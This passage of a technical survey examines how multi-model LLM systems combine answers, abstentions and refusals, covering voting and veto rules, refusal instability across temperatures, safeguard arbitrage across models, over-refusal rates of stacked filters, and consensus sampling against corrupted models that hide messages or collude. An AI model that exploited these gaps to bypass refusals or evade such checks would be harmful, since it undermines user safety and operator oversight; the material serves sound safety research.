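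Win rates and accuracy don't show whether a proposer's abstention reached the final text. A researcher could measure this by adapting Wolf and colleagues' design to replace the deceptive agent with one that says it doesn't know, include both answerable and unanswerable questions, and check the final texts for any sign of that doubt. Since an aggregator's wording varies from run to run, the test would need several runs with the abstention and several without it.

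### Suppressed minorities in medical systems

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for lost dissent in systems that imitate a meeting of medical specialists. Model instances take on roles such as cardiologist or radiologist, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. The researchers first identified ten recurrent failures in records of such discussions. They then had a model check for these failures during discussions of 14,400 cases, which covered six systems and six sets of medical questions, some of them about images.

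In one of the ten failures, an incorrect consensus suppresses a correct minority view. This happened in 5.11% of cases, counting each case once regardless of how many rounds the discussion had. Because the total includes cases where nobody dissented or the consensus was right, the risk that a correct minority is suppressed must be higher than 5%.

For comparison, when He and colleagues had three models vote, the majority overruled a correct dissenter on about 10% of all questions. The tasks and models differed too much to conclude that synthesis treats minority answers better than voting does.

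The estimate depends on the accuracy of the checking model. Zhu and colleagues compared its judgments with the majority verdict of three medical experts on 400 examples, 20 flagged and 20 unflagged for each type of failure. The experts disagreed with 48 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 unflagged examples. If those error rates applied equally to suppressed minorities, about a quarter of the flagged cases would be false alarms, and 3% of the unflagged cases, which are far more numerous, would be real failures. The corrected estimate would be just under 7%.

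Other failures were more common when the systems wrote their joint answers. In 28.76% of cases, the answer relied on the authority of a role instead of the evidence. This became more frequent with each attempt at synthesis, rising from 35.30% at the first to 68.75% at the third. Part of the rise may be due to selection, if only the harder cases go to a third round.

In 5.48% of cases, the system overlooked a contradiction in the agents' reasoning. In one example, several agents chose the same option for reasons that could not all be true, and the system reported this as a consensus. A vote on the options would also have missed the contradiction, but a synthesis adds a fluent explanation that could make the agreement look better founded than it was. Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians treat even a unanimous AI recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis.

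### Reporting that there was no agreement

A system can also check a synthesis before releasing it. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, simulated a crisis committee whose members argue over a fixed budget, sometimes with conflicting data. After the debate, their system works as follows:

1. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes a joint recommendation.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks each sentence against the record of the debate.
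3. If the record supports fewer than 95% of the sentences, the first model revises them. It gets three attempts in all.
4. If the text still falls short, the system issues a *divergence report*, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources in conflict.

A divergence report is an abstention by the system, and it can occur when every member of the committee took a firm position.

In the debates with severe conflict, the record supported an average of 29% of the sentences in the first drafts and 62% after revision. The system issued a divergence report in 75% of these debates and 60% of the milder ones. The first drafts for mild conflicts were less well supported, at 18%, so conflict can't be the main reason for the unsupported sentences. The prompt may be a better explanation, because it pressed the writer for a consensus and gave it no option to report that there was none. The check may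 also be too strict for recommendations, which normally go beyond what the participants said.

The choice of checker mattered greatly. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own work, it wrongly approved 85.6% of the unsafe compromises. The stronger model's verdicts are not independent evidence either, because the score is based on that model's own judgments of what counts as supported.

Masłowski and Chudziak also showed the results to 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects. Two thirds found the ordinary synthesis more fluent and diplomatic. But in a deadlocked case, 75.8% judged the divergence report more faithful to the evidence, and they trusted it more, rating it 3.27 out of 5 against 2.45 for the invented compromise. The sample was small and included few people who make such decisions for a living, but the results suggest that users don't necessarily mind when a system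 reports that it could not reach agreement.

### Summarising the spread of answers

All of these aggregators try to produce the best single answer. An aggregator could instead describe what the instances said and how many said each thing. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, give the example of a model that is asked for the main city of France and replies that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille is possible. Their SelfReflect metric measures how faithfully such a summary represents the answers the model might have given.

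Let *A* be a set of sampled answers, *S* a summary and *B* one more answer from the same model. In an ideal summary,

I(A; B) = I(S; B)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In other words, the summary is as useful as the full set of samples for predicting what the model would answer next. SelfReflect tests this by hiding words:

1. Draw a new answer from the model and hide one word of it.
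2. Give a second model the question, the rest of the answer and the summary, and record the probabilities it assigns to possible missing words.
3. Repeat this with the sampled answers in place of the summary.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and average it over many words, answers and questions. A lower score means a more faithful summary.

In the earlier panel, six instances dated *Casino Royale* to 2006 and two dated it to 1967. Given those answers, the second model might predict a missing year as 2006 with 75% probability and 1967 with 25%. Given only the summary "2006", it would put nearly all the probability on 2006, and the summary is penalized for the difference. If some of the sampled answers say "I don't know", a summary that omits this is also penalized, because it makes the words of those answers harder to predict.

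SelfReflect scored summaries that expressed uncertainty higher than ones that gave only the majority answer in 95% of comparisons. An ordinary model judge, asked to rate how well each summary matched the samples, did so in only 25%. Developers who use such a judge to improve their aggregator could therefore inadvertently train the aggregator to leave out minority answers.

Kirchhof and colleagues found that even advanced reasoning models struggle to describe the spread of their own answers without help, but can summarise it faithfully after sampling several answers. In a mixture of agents, the aggregator already has several answers to summarise. If it leaves out doubt, this may be due more to a prompt that asks for a single refined answer than to a lack of ability. A designer could test this by asking for a summary of the spread instead.

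A faithful summary still reproduces errors that the instances share. If nine of ten copies make the same mistake, the summary will accurately show the model's confidence in a wrong answer as about 90%.

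## How refusals survive different combining rules

Suppose nine of ten instances write out instructions for something dangerous and the tenth refuses. A summary that accurately reports both responses still contains the instructions. On a factual question, the combining rule should find a good response even if only one instance gives it, but on a dangerous request it has to keep every helpful response from the user, because one is enough to cause harm.

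A refusal can therefore act as a *veto*, which stops the system from helping regardless of what the other instances wrote, rather than count as a missing vote. Lim and colleagues note that a model may refuse a request it is able to fulfil. Nine sets of working instructions show only that the request is feasible, which is not a reason against refusing it.

When one of ten instances refuses a request, the other nine have in effect judged it acceptable. If the one refused by chance, the nine-to-one split is good evidence that the refusal was a mistake. So the case for letting a single refusal veto the answer depends partly on how random refusals are.

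### How often refusals flip between runs

For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. A prompt *flips* if its five responses at one temperature don't all get the same label.

| Prompts that flip at a temperature of | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
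|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the five responses should be identical. Larsen attributes the flips to small differences in how graphics chips round numbers and to errors by the labelling model. At least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen2.5 at temperature 0 were only labelling errors.

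Among the topics tested, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses across all temperatures had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. The choice of combining rule may therefore matter more for requests whose harmfulness is debatable than for the ones that worry people most.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked at seven open models, including some from 2026 with up to 27 billion parameters. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature 0, the researchers drew ten more responses. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of these prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, between 15% and 38% did. Some of the prompts were harmless, so losing a refusal was not always bad. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

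### How far different models' refusals overlap

Runs of one model mostly refuse the same prompts, but different models have different policies. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the best published comparison, which tested models on about 1,100 prompts that look harmful but are not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the prompts that Claude refused.

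These two percentages are enough to work out what a two-model panel would do. For every 100 harmless prompts that GPT-4.5 refuses, Claude refuses 67 of them and about 20 others. A panel in which either model can veto therefore refuses about 120 prompts, and a panel that requires both to refuse refuses 67. The overlap was above 80% for prompts that Qwen2.5-32B or DeepSeek-V3 refused, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models' refusals are largely a subset of what the others refuse. If so, adding one of these models to a cautious panel would produce few extra vetoes, while adding a cautious model to a permissive panel could produce many.

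The models are from 2025 and earlier. To make the prompts hard, the program that generated them kept only those that at least one of four test models had refused. Eight models refused 41% of them on average, compared with 6% to 20% on four older sets of harmless prompts.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a person puts dangerous requests to several models and exploits the gaps between their policies. Their benchmark contains 398 biology prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer, and they hope developers will use it to agree on a common minimum standard. A panel of different models that discards refusals exploits these gaps automatically, even if the user never intended it.

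### Five instances under different rules

Suppose five instances decide independently, and each refuses a harmful request 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time.

| The system refuses if | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| the only instance refuses (no panel) | 80% | 10% |
| all five refuse | 33% | 0.001% |
| at least three refuse (majority) | 94% | 0.9% |
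| at least two refuse | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| at least one refuses (veto) | 99.97% | 41% |

Few designers would choose to require all five instances to refuse, but a system ends up with this rule if its software discards refusals as unreadable and returns whatever answers remain. The rule is much less safe than using a single instance, and adding instances makes it worse. With ten, it refuses the harmful request only 11% of the time. A veto blocks more harmless requests as instances are added, reaching 65% with ten. A majority rule becomes more accurate on both harmful and harmless requests as the panel grows, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

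Refusing only when at least two of five instances refuse works better than relying on a single instance, for both harmful and harmless requests. A lone refusal out of five is weak grounds for refusing because it occurs on 33% of harmless requests and only 0.64% of harmful ones, which makes it about 51 times as likely on a harmless request. Three refusals are 25 times as likely on a harmful request as on a harmless one.

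Whether a veto is still worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. Requiring one refusal instead of two to block a request stops a few more of the harmful ones but causes many more wrongful refusals. This is worthwhile only if one dangerous response does more than about 5,000 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. That could well be true for help with a biological weapon but is surely false for song lyrics, so a system might reasonably use different rules for different subjects.

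There are formal bounds for the same comparison. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), *W* models each give a harmful output with probability *p*. If one harmful output makes the whole system harmful, its risk is at most

W · p

and if it takes a majority, and the models are independent with *p* below one half, the risk is at most

exp( −2W (½ − p)² )

Suppose five instances each help with a harmful request 20% of the time, independently of one another. The upper bound on the chance that at least one helps is 100%, while the true chance is 67%. For a majority, the bound is 41% and the true chance is 6%, so the bounds are of little use for small panels. Someone relying on the majority bound would use 27 instances to get the risk below 1% (counting odd sizes only), when 13 would be enough.

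Under every rule in the table, the system decides whether to help before it chooses a helpful response. A plurality vote that settles both at once can give a different result. If three instances write different essays and two refuse, and the software groups the refusals together, the refusals win because they have two votes and each essay has only one. For open-ended requests, the system in effect refuses whenever two instances do, perhaps unintentionally.

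### Refusals by copies of one model

The figures above assume that instances decide independently, but copies of one model are far from independent. If five independent instances each refused with a probability of 80%, all five would make the same choice on only 33% of harmful prompts. In Larsen's tests at a temperature of 1, all five responses had the same label on 76–87% of prompts.

A more realistic model with the same average refusal rate might always refuse 70% of harmful requests, never refuse 10%, and refuse the remaining 20% half the time. Five runs would then disagree on about 19% of requests, which is within Larsen's range. The system would refuse 71% of harmful requests if all five runs must refuse, 80% by majority, and 89% if any one run can veto. The majority rule no longer improves on a single run, which also refuses 80%, and no rule makes the system refuse the 10% of requests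 that the model never refuses.

When the instances are copies of one model, a veto is less useful than the figures for independent instances suggest, but it also blocks fewer harmless requests. If the model always refuses 8% of harmless requests and refuses another 4% half the time, a single run refuses 10% of them and a five-instance veto refuses 12%, far below the 41% in the table.

A designer can also let one run decide whether the system refuses. Howard and colleagues start generating a response at temperature 0 and compare its opening words with a list of known refusals. If the response is a refusal, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples normally at a higher temperature. A few words are usually enough to identify a refusal because refusals tend to open alike; 87 of 91 refusals by one Qwen model began "I'm sorry, but I".

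At a temperature of 2, this check raised the share of original refusals that survived in a single response from 91.9% to 98.3%, and added only 2–4% to the typical response time for requests that the model did not refuse. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal among ten responses fell from 15–38% to 2–12%. The same check could run once for a whole panel. Since only that run could veto an answer, adding instances would not increase wrongful vetoes. But the check does not help if the run at temperature 0 complies with a harmful request.

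Some techniques for getting around refusals work on many models at once, so even a panel of different models offers limited protection against them.

### Filters that act as vetoes

Many refusals come from a separate classifier, which providers often place in front of the model and which can block a prompt before the model reads it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened several commercial models on 7,664 prompts. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 were harmless according to their source datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 such blocks, and two smaller models had none.

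If a classifier gives the same verdict every time, a block stops all five instances behind it, whatever the combining rule. In a panel of models from different providers, the same block may stop only one model, which may return an error or an empty response. If the software discards that output as unusable, the other models answer, and the final answer may show no trace of the block.

Stacking filters, like giving every instance a veto, increases the number of harmless prompts that are refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around an older open model. Four had adjustable thresholds, which the researchers set so that each blocked 1% of ordinary instructions, but that rate did not hold for other harmless prompts. From the safeguards' individual results, the researchers estimated that the full stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless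 prompts, but it refused 83%. One likely reason is that some safeguards rewrite the prompt, so later ones don't receive the user's original text.

### Responses mistaken for refusals

A veto also depends on software that can recognise a refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators checked 500 responses that a model judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. An automatic check of all 218,901 supposed refusals in the study, from 26 models, flagged 36.5% as probably not genuine. The rate was especially high for a few models that tend to write long, hedged and off-topic responses.

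Even rare mistakes add up under a veto. If the software misreads 2% of helpful responses as refusals, a panel of five will wrongly refuse nearly 10% of the requests that all five instances answered. This would almost never happen under a majority rule.

Judges can also mistake don't-know answers for refusals. Howard and colleagues compared a panel of three judges with human labels on 50 responses. The panel differed from the human majority on five, each time seeing a refusal where most of the humans did not. Two of these responses declined requests about fictional things, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records. Under a veto rule, such a request would stop the system even though it merely has no answer.

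Some responses are partly refusals. Zhang and colleagues put responses that help with the safe reading of a request and decline the rest in their own category. The gap between two of their measures suggests that Microsoft's Phi-4 models responded this way to roughly 30–40% of the harmless prompts. A rule that only distinguishes help from refusal has to count such a response as one or the other, even though it may be the best response available.

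### Consensus sampling

Counting refusals ignores how probable each model's response was. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) introduces a method, consensus sampling, that uses the probability each model assigns to a response. It is designed for dangers that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary image or a security hole planted in a long program. If several models assign similar probability to a response, it is unlikely to be the work of one corrupted model.

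The operator has *k* models and chooses two numbers: *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, and *R*, the maximum number of rounds. The method then works like this:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw a response *y* from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models would produce exactly *y*, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Accept *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest values divided by the average of all *k*.
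4. If *y* fails, start again. After *R* failures, abstain.

A response that only one model favours has small values at the bottom of the list and usually fails. The chance of drawing *y* in step 1 is the average of all *k* probabilities, which cancels the denominator in step 3. Each round therefore outputs *y* with a probability equal to the average of its *s* smallest values. Adding this up over all possible responses gives the chance that a round produces any output,

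Z = Σ_y (1/s) Σ_{i=1}^{s} p_(i)(y)

where p_(i)(y) is the *i*-th smallest probability. The system abstains if every round fails, which has probability

(1 − Z)^R

The safety guarantee follows from the same fact. The average of the *s* smallest values can't exceed the average over any particular *s* models, including the *s* safest. So for any set *U* of unsafe responses,

P(output in U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

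where a model's risk is the probability that it produces something in *U*. If the safest models each have a risk of one in 100,000 and *R* is 3, the system's risk is at most three in 100,000, however the other models behave. The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe or what counts as unsafe. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can abstain less without a worse guarantee.

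In a small demonstration with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when given one round, and on no prompts when given four. The corrupted source was easy to catch because it assigned all its probability to its own image.

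### Three models, one of which always refuses

The method treats a refusal like any other text, so whether it survives depends on how many models would have written it.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 of helping with a request, and otherwise all refuse in the same words. For simplicity, suppose their helpful responses are identical too. With *s* = 2, the two smallest probabilities for help are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4, and the two smallest for refusal are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. *Z* is the sum, 0.55, so the probability that three rounds all fail is 0.45³, or 9%. The remaining 91% is split between help and refusal in the ratio of 0.4 to 0.15.

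| Models assumed safe | Help | Refusal text | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| s = 2 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| s = 3 | 57% | 43% | 0% |

With *s* = 1, the smallest probability for help is zero, so no round can return it and the lone refuser has a veto. With *s* = 3, the rule accepts every draw, so it returns a randomly chosen model's response. With *s* = 2, help is more likely than under random choice, because the rule discounts a strong preference for refusing when only one model has it.

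If helping would be dangerous, only *s* = 1 gives any guarantee in this example. The safest model has no risk, so the bound is zero. With *s* = 2, the two safest models have an average risk of 0.4. The bound is three times that, or 1.2, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the risk. The guarantee is meaningful only if the models assumed safe almost never produce the unsafe response.

The wording of the refusals also matters. If each model refuses in its own words, no two models share a refusal text, and with *s* = 2 no refusal can pass. The system then helps 78% of the time and abstains 22% of the time, although every model is as likely to help as before. The result is the same if the models return an empty response instead of a written refusal and each empty draw uses up a round. Kalai and colleagues allow for empty responses, which the algorithm skips. But with *s* = 1, the lone refuser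 still blocks help entirely, because its probability of helping is zero.

### Why the models must overlap but not be identical

The abstention rate depends on the models' *overlap*. For two models, overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities for that response. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, consensus sampling with *s* = 2 abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, where R is the number of rounds. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the guaranteed limit on risk is then 44 times the safe models' average risk.

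Long responses are a serious problem for this method because two harmless models may have almost no chance of writing the same 500 words. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Overlap is much more likely when the output is a yes or no, a chemical formula or a short fact. For refusals, this suggests applying the method to a one-word verdict on whether to help, as the example above in effect does. The guarantee would then cover the verdict but not what the chosen model writes afterward.

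They also suggest having several large models pass short hints to one small model, which writes the response. A small model is less likely to hide something in its output, and its responses would be more uniform.

At the other extreme, identical models overlap completely. They all assign the same probability to any given response, so the average of the smallest *s* probabilities equals the average of all *k*, and step 3 always accepts. The system therefore returns the first response it draws. If five copies each refuse 80% of the time, the system also refuses 80% of the time and never abstains, whatever *s* the operator chooses (as long as there is at least one round). A veto would pick up differences between the copies' runs, but consensus sampling compares their probabilities, which are the same. It can help a panel of copies only if something makes those probabilities differ, such as different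 system instructions.

### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being easy to sabotage. Unsafe models can agree to assign almost no probability to a safe response, which lowers the average of the *s* smallest values, so the response is usually rejected. The lone refuser in the example blocks help in the same way, and the method can't distinguish principled refusal from sabotage.

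The paper's alternative, *reliable consensus sampling*, begins with the same rounds but stores every rejected response along with its acceptance probability. If all *R* rounds fail, it goes on as follows:

1. Keep the *s* stored responses with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than *s*.
2. For each, add up the *k − s* largest probabilities that the models assign to it.
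3. Return the response with the highest total.

The system now always returns something. The guarantee has an extra term:

P(output in U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where *ρ* is the chance that the added steps return an unsafe response. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as *R* grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the original method's abstention rate, which averaged 76% in the paper's own tests. Most of the variant's responses must therefore have come from the added steps, where the original guarantee doesn't apply.

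A lone refuser loses its veto under this variant. In the three-model example with *s* = 1, the system returns help whenever all three rounds draw it, which happens 18% of the time. (The paper's guarantee assumes that most models are safe, so it doesn't cover a case in which only one of three is.)

The tests used simulated models, with probabilities based on the outputs of three Qwen models, and counted a response as safe if it came from a safe model. The paper reports the share of safe responses and the abstention rate. The rest must have come from unsafe models:

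| Situation | Original: safe / unsafe / abstained | Variant: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the models unsafe | 20% / 8% / 72% | 83% / 17% |
| Half of the models unsafe | 16% / 12% / 73% | 81% / 19% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1% / 16% / 83% | 68% / 32% |

The paper presents this as a large gain in safety because the share of safe responses rises in every row, but it counts abstentions as failures. The variant also released more responses from unsafe models in every row, and about twice as many in the first and last. The original method suits an operator who would rather return nothing than something dangerous, even though it abstains on most requests. That abstention rate would make the system nearly useless for everyday requests, where the variant looks like the better choice.

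## Whether the combined answer's confidence reflects its members' doubt

An abstention that doesn't change the combined answer can still lower the confidence in it. This depends on the formula used to calculate confidence from the responses, and lower confidence is not always better.

### Agreement share as a confidence score

The simplest formula is the agreement share. Suppose *v* of *n* instances gave the winning answer and *a* abstained. A system that keeps the abstentions in the denominator reports v / n, and one that drops them reports

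v / (n − a)

which is higher by a factor of n / (n − a). In the ten-instance panel with three don't-know answers, dropping them raised A's share from 40% to 57%. If nine instances abstain and one answers, dropping the abstentions raises the share from 10% to 100%.

Weighted votes can lose abstentions in the same way. *MARGIN* (2026) adds up the calibrated confidence of the models behind each answer and selects the answer with the highest total. In its coding tests, an empty or missing program forms no group, so it doesn't affect the totals.

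Even with abstentions kept in the denominator, the share is not a probability of being right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured a model's agreement with itself at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Agreement fell steadily from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose, but the accuracy of single responses stayed at about 37% up to 1.6 and was 33% at 2.0. An operator could therefore more than halve the stated confidence by raising the temperature, with little effect on accuracy.

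Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared agreement with accuracy on a larger scale. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 responses per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for a total of 265,000. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the results were as follows:

| Model | Average agreement share | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong when at least 80% agreed |
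|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often, but they were no more accurate than the mini version's. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 across two tests.

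Current models score far higher than this on GPQA, so the exact error rates will not carry over to them. However, Ding saw a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models. Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.6, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet's.

An operator can correct the reported confidence by running the system on questions with known answers. If answers with at least 80% agreement are right 52% of the time, the system should report 52% for them. A new model, prompt or temperature requires a new measurement. Counting abstentions and dissent separately would probably help too. Seven votes out of ten give a share of 70% whether the other three members said "I don't know" or dissented, but there is no reason to expect the combined answer to be right equally often in both cases.

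Conformity in discussion also inflates the share, an effect that *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) calls "communication-induced over-confidence". Calculating the share from the instances' first answers avoids this.

### What a don't-know answer does to a probability

Instances can also state probabilities. Suppose two instances give a statement a 0.9 chance of being true and a third doesn't know. If the software enters 0.5 for the third, the result depends on how it combines the numbers:

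| Combining rule | With the don't-know answer as 0.5 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Average the log odds | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Take the median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Multiplying odds is the rule behind the optimal vote weights for juries, and it again assumes independent evidence and two outcomes that are equally likely at the outset. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Two instances at 0.9 and a third at 0.5 therefore give combined odds of 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 to 1, which is a probability of 81/82, or about 0.99. The third instance's abstention multiplies the odds by one, so the result is the same as if that instance were absent.

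That is the right treatment if the third instance merely lacks information that the other two have. If it abstained because the question has a flaw that the others missed, the average of 0.77 may be closer to the truth. An operator can find out which forecast works better by scoring both on past questions that produced the same pattern. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. The forecast closer to the true frequency gets the lower, better score. The midpoint between 0.77 and 0.90 is about 0.83, so the average with the abstention was the better forecast if such statements were true less than 83% of the time.

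Entering 50% for an instance that doesn't know is correct only when the two outcomes are equally likely before any evidence is considered. An instance that knows nothing should give the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens in general. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two instances forecast a 30% chance of rain and a third doesn't know. Entering 50% for the third raises the average from 30% to 37%, while entering 10% lowers it to 23%.

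The mistake is worse when the system multiplies. With a base rate, the rule becomes

final odds = base odds × Π (odds of member *i* / base odds)

The two forecasts of 30% then combine to 62%, because each is independent evidence that rain is more likely than usual. Adding a third forecast of 10%, the usual chance of rain, leaves this unchanged. If the third member instead says "I don't know" and is entered at 50%, the combined forecast rises to 94%, so the system would treat "I don't know" as strong evidence of rain.

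A refusal should not enter these calculations at all, since it is not a judgement about whether the statement is true.

### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious

Averaging has a bias even when nobody abstains. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that if several forecasters are each calibrated but don't always agree, their average is generally underconfident, meaning too close to the middle.

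Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example that shows why. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3, and one who sees tails should say 0. If they see separate flips, the average compares with the truth like this:

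| Flips | Average forecast | True chance of the two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 0% | 0% |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their average doesn't reflect that there were two flips. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that when calibrated forecasts are averaged, the average's underconfidence is proportional to the forecasters' expected disagreement.

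The standard remedy is *extremizing*, which moves the average away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. One common formula raises the odds to a power above one, such as the square root of 3 (about 1.73). This turns 0.77 into 0.89, which restores most of the confidence that the don't-know answer had removed. Another formula is the *beta transform*, proposed by Ranjan and Gneiting. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that its simplest version raises averages that are above 0.5 and lowers those that are below it.

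Pushing a forecast away from 0.5 also goes wrong when the base rate is far from 0.5. A 30% forecast of rain in Phoenix is above the base rate, so the push should raise it, but the formula above lowers it to 19%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, distinguish two causes of the underconfidence:

- *Noise.* Probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so random errors near either end mostly push the average towards the middle. If three runs give 0.82, 0.95 and 0.99, the average is 0.92. The median, 0.95, doesn't have this problem.
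- *Divided evidence.* Forecasters moderate their estimates because they know that they have seen only part of the evidence. If others have seen different parts and lean the same way, the group should be more confident than any of its members.

### Why the remedy can mislead for copies of one model

The second reason depends on the forecasters having different evidence. If both forecasters in the coin example see the same flip, the right combined forecast is 2/3, and any outward push makes it worse. Satopää and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the two forecasts alone whether the forecasters saw the same flip, since both forecasts are 2/3 either way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states the general rule that the less the forecasters' information overlaps, the larger the push should be.

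Copies of a model with the same prompt have nearly the same evidence. If ten copies each give a probability of 0.7 based on the same remembered facts, the combined probability should also be 0.7, their average. Multiplying their odds would give 0.9998, because it counts the same evidence ten times.

The information the copies use may not overlap completely. Satopää and colleagues note that people with the same information may use different parts of it, and separate runs may do so too, especially if each searches the web itself. The noise in the copies' estimates also justifies a small push, though taking the median would serve the same purpose.

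Forecasting experiments give mixed results on whether pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1 improves accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the web and estimate probabilities for 1,587 questions about events after its training data ended. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score, where lower is better, by 6.57%. Pushing single forecasts towards 0 or 1, with an exponent of 1.73, raised it by 1.68%. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), however, a similar push after averaging brought the system level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

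One possible explanation is that the push can correct a different fault, hedging. Language models often hedge their forecasts towards 0.5, and a model that does this needs a push even when it runs only once. How far to push then depends on the model, and an operator can estimate it from past forecasts. Agreement among more copies is no reason to push further.

Reading the runs' reasoning can work better than averaging their probabilities. Yuan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on past outcomes to read ten GPT-5.1 runs on the same question, including their reasoning, and revise the forecast. This lowered the Brier score by 8.88%, compared with 6.57% for averaging. In their main method, where the model read forecasts on related questions, the score fell by 9.32% with the reasoning and only 2.67% without it. The reasoning apparently contains information about how far to trust each forecast,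 beyond what the probabilities provide.

Answers from different models vary more than repeated answers from one model. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked three older models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of one estimate from each model beat 68% of the individual estimates on average. Sampling each model repeatedly at several temperatures added no significant benefit. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it. Repeated runs of one model could agree closely on an estimate that is too low, and a confidence score based on their spread would then be too high.

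That study measured accuracy, not calibration. It also gave the models no way to express doubt, since they were instructed to "Output only the number and nothing else".

### Discounting evidence that two agents share

Between counting evidence twice and ignoring the second opinion, a system can count it in part. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, fitted the right fraction from data. Their main method combines two models as follows:

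1. Each model answers separately and gets a confidence *c*, either from its own statement or from its token probabilities. A correction fitted on labelled questions makes these numbers better calibrated.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning and answers again.
3. The system adopts a model's second answer only if its confidence has risen by more than a fitted amount. Otherwise it keeps the first answer.
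4. The system converts the two remaining confidences into log odds, ℓ = ln( c / (1 − c) ), and combines them.

If the two answers match, the combined log odds are

w (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

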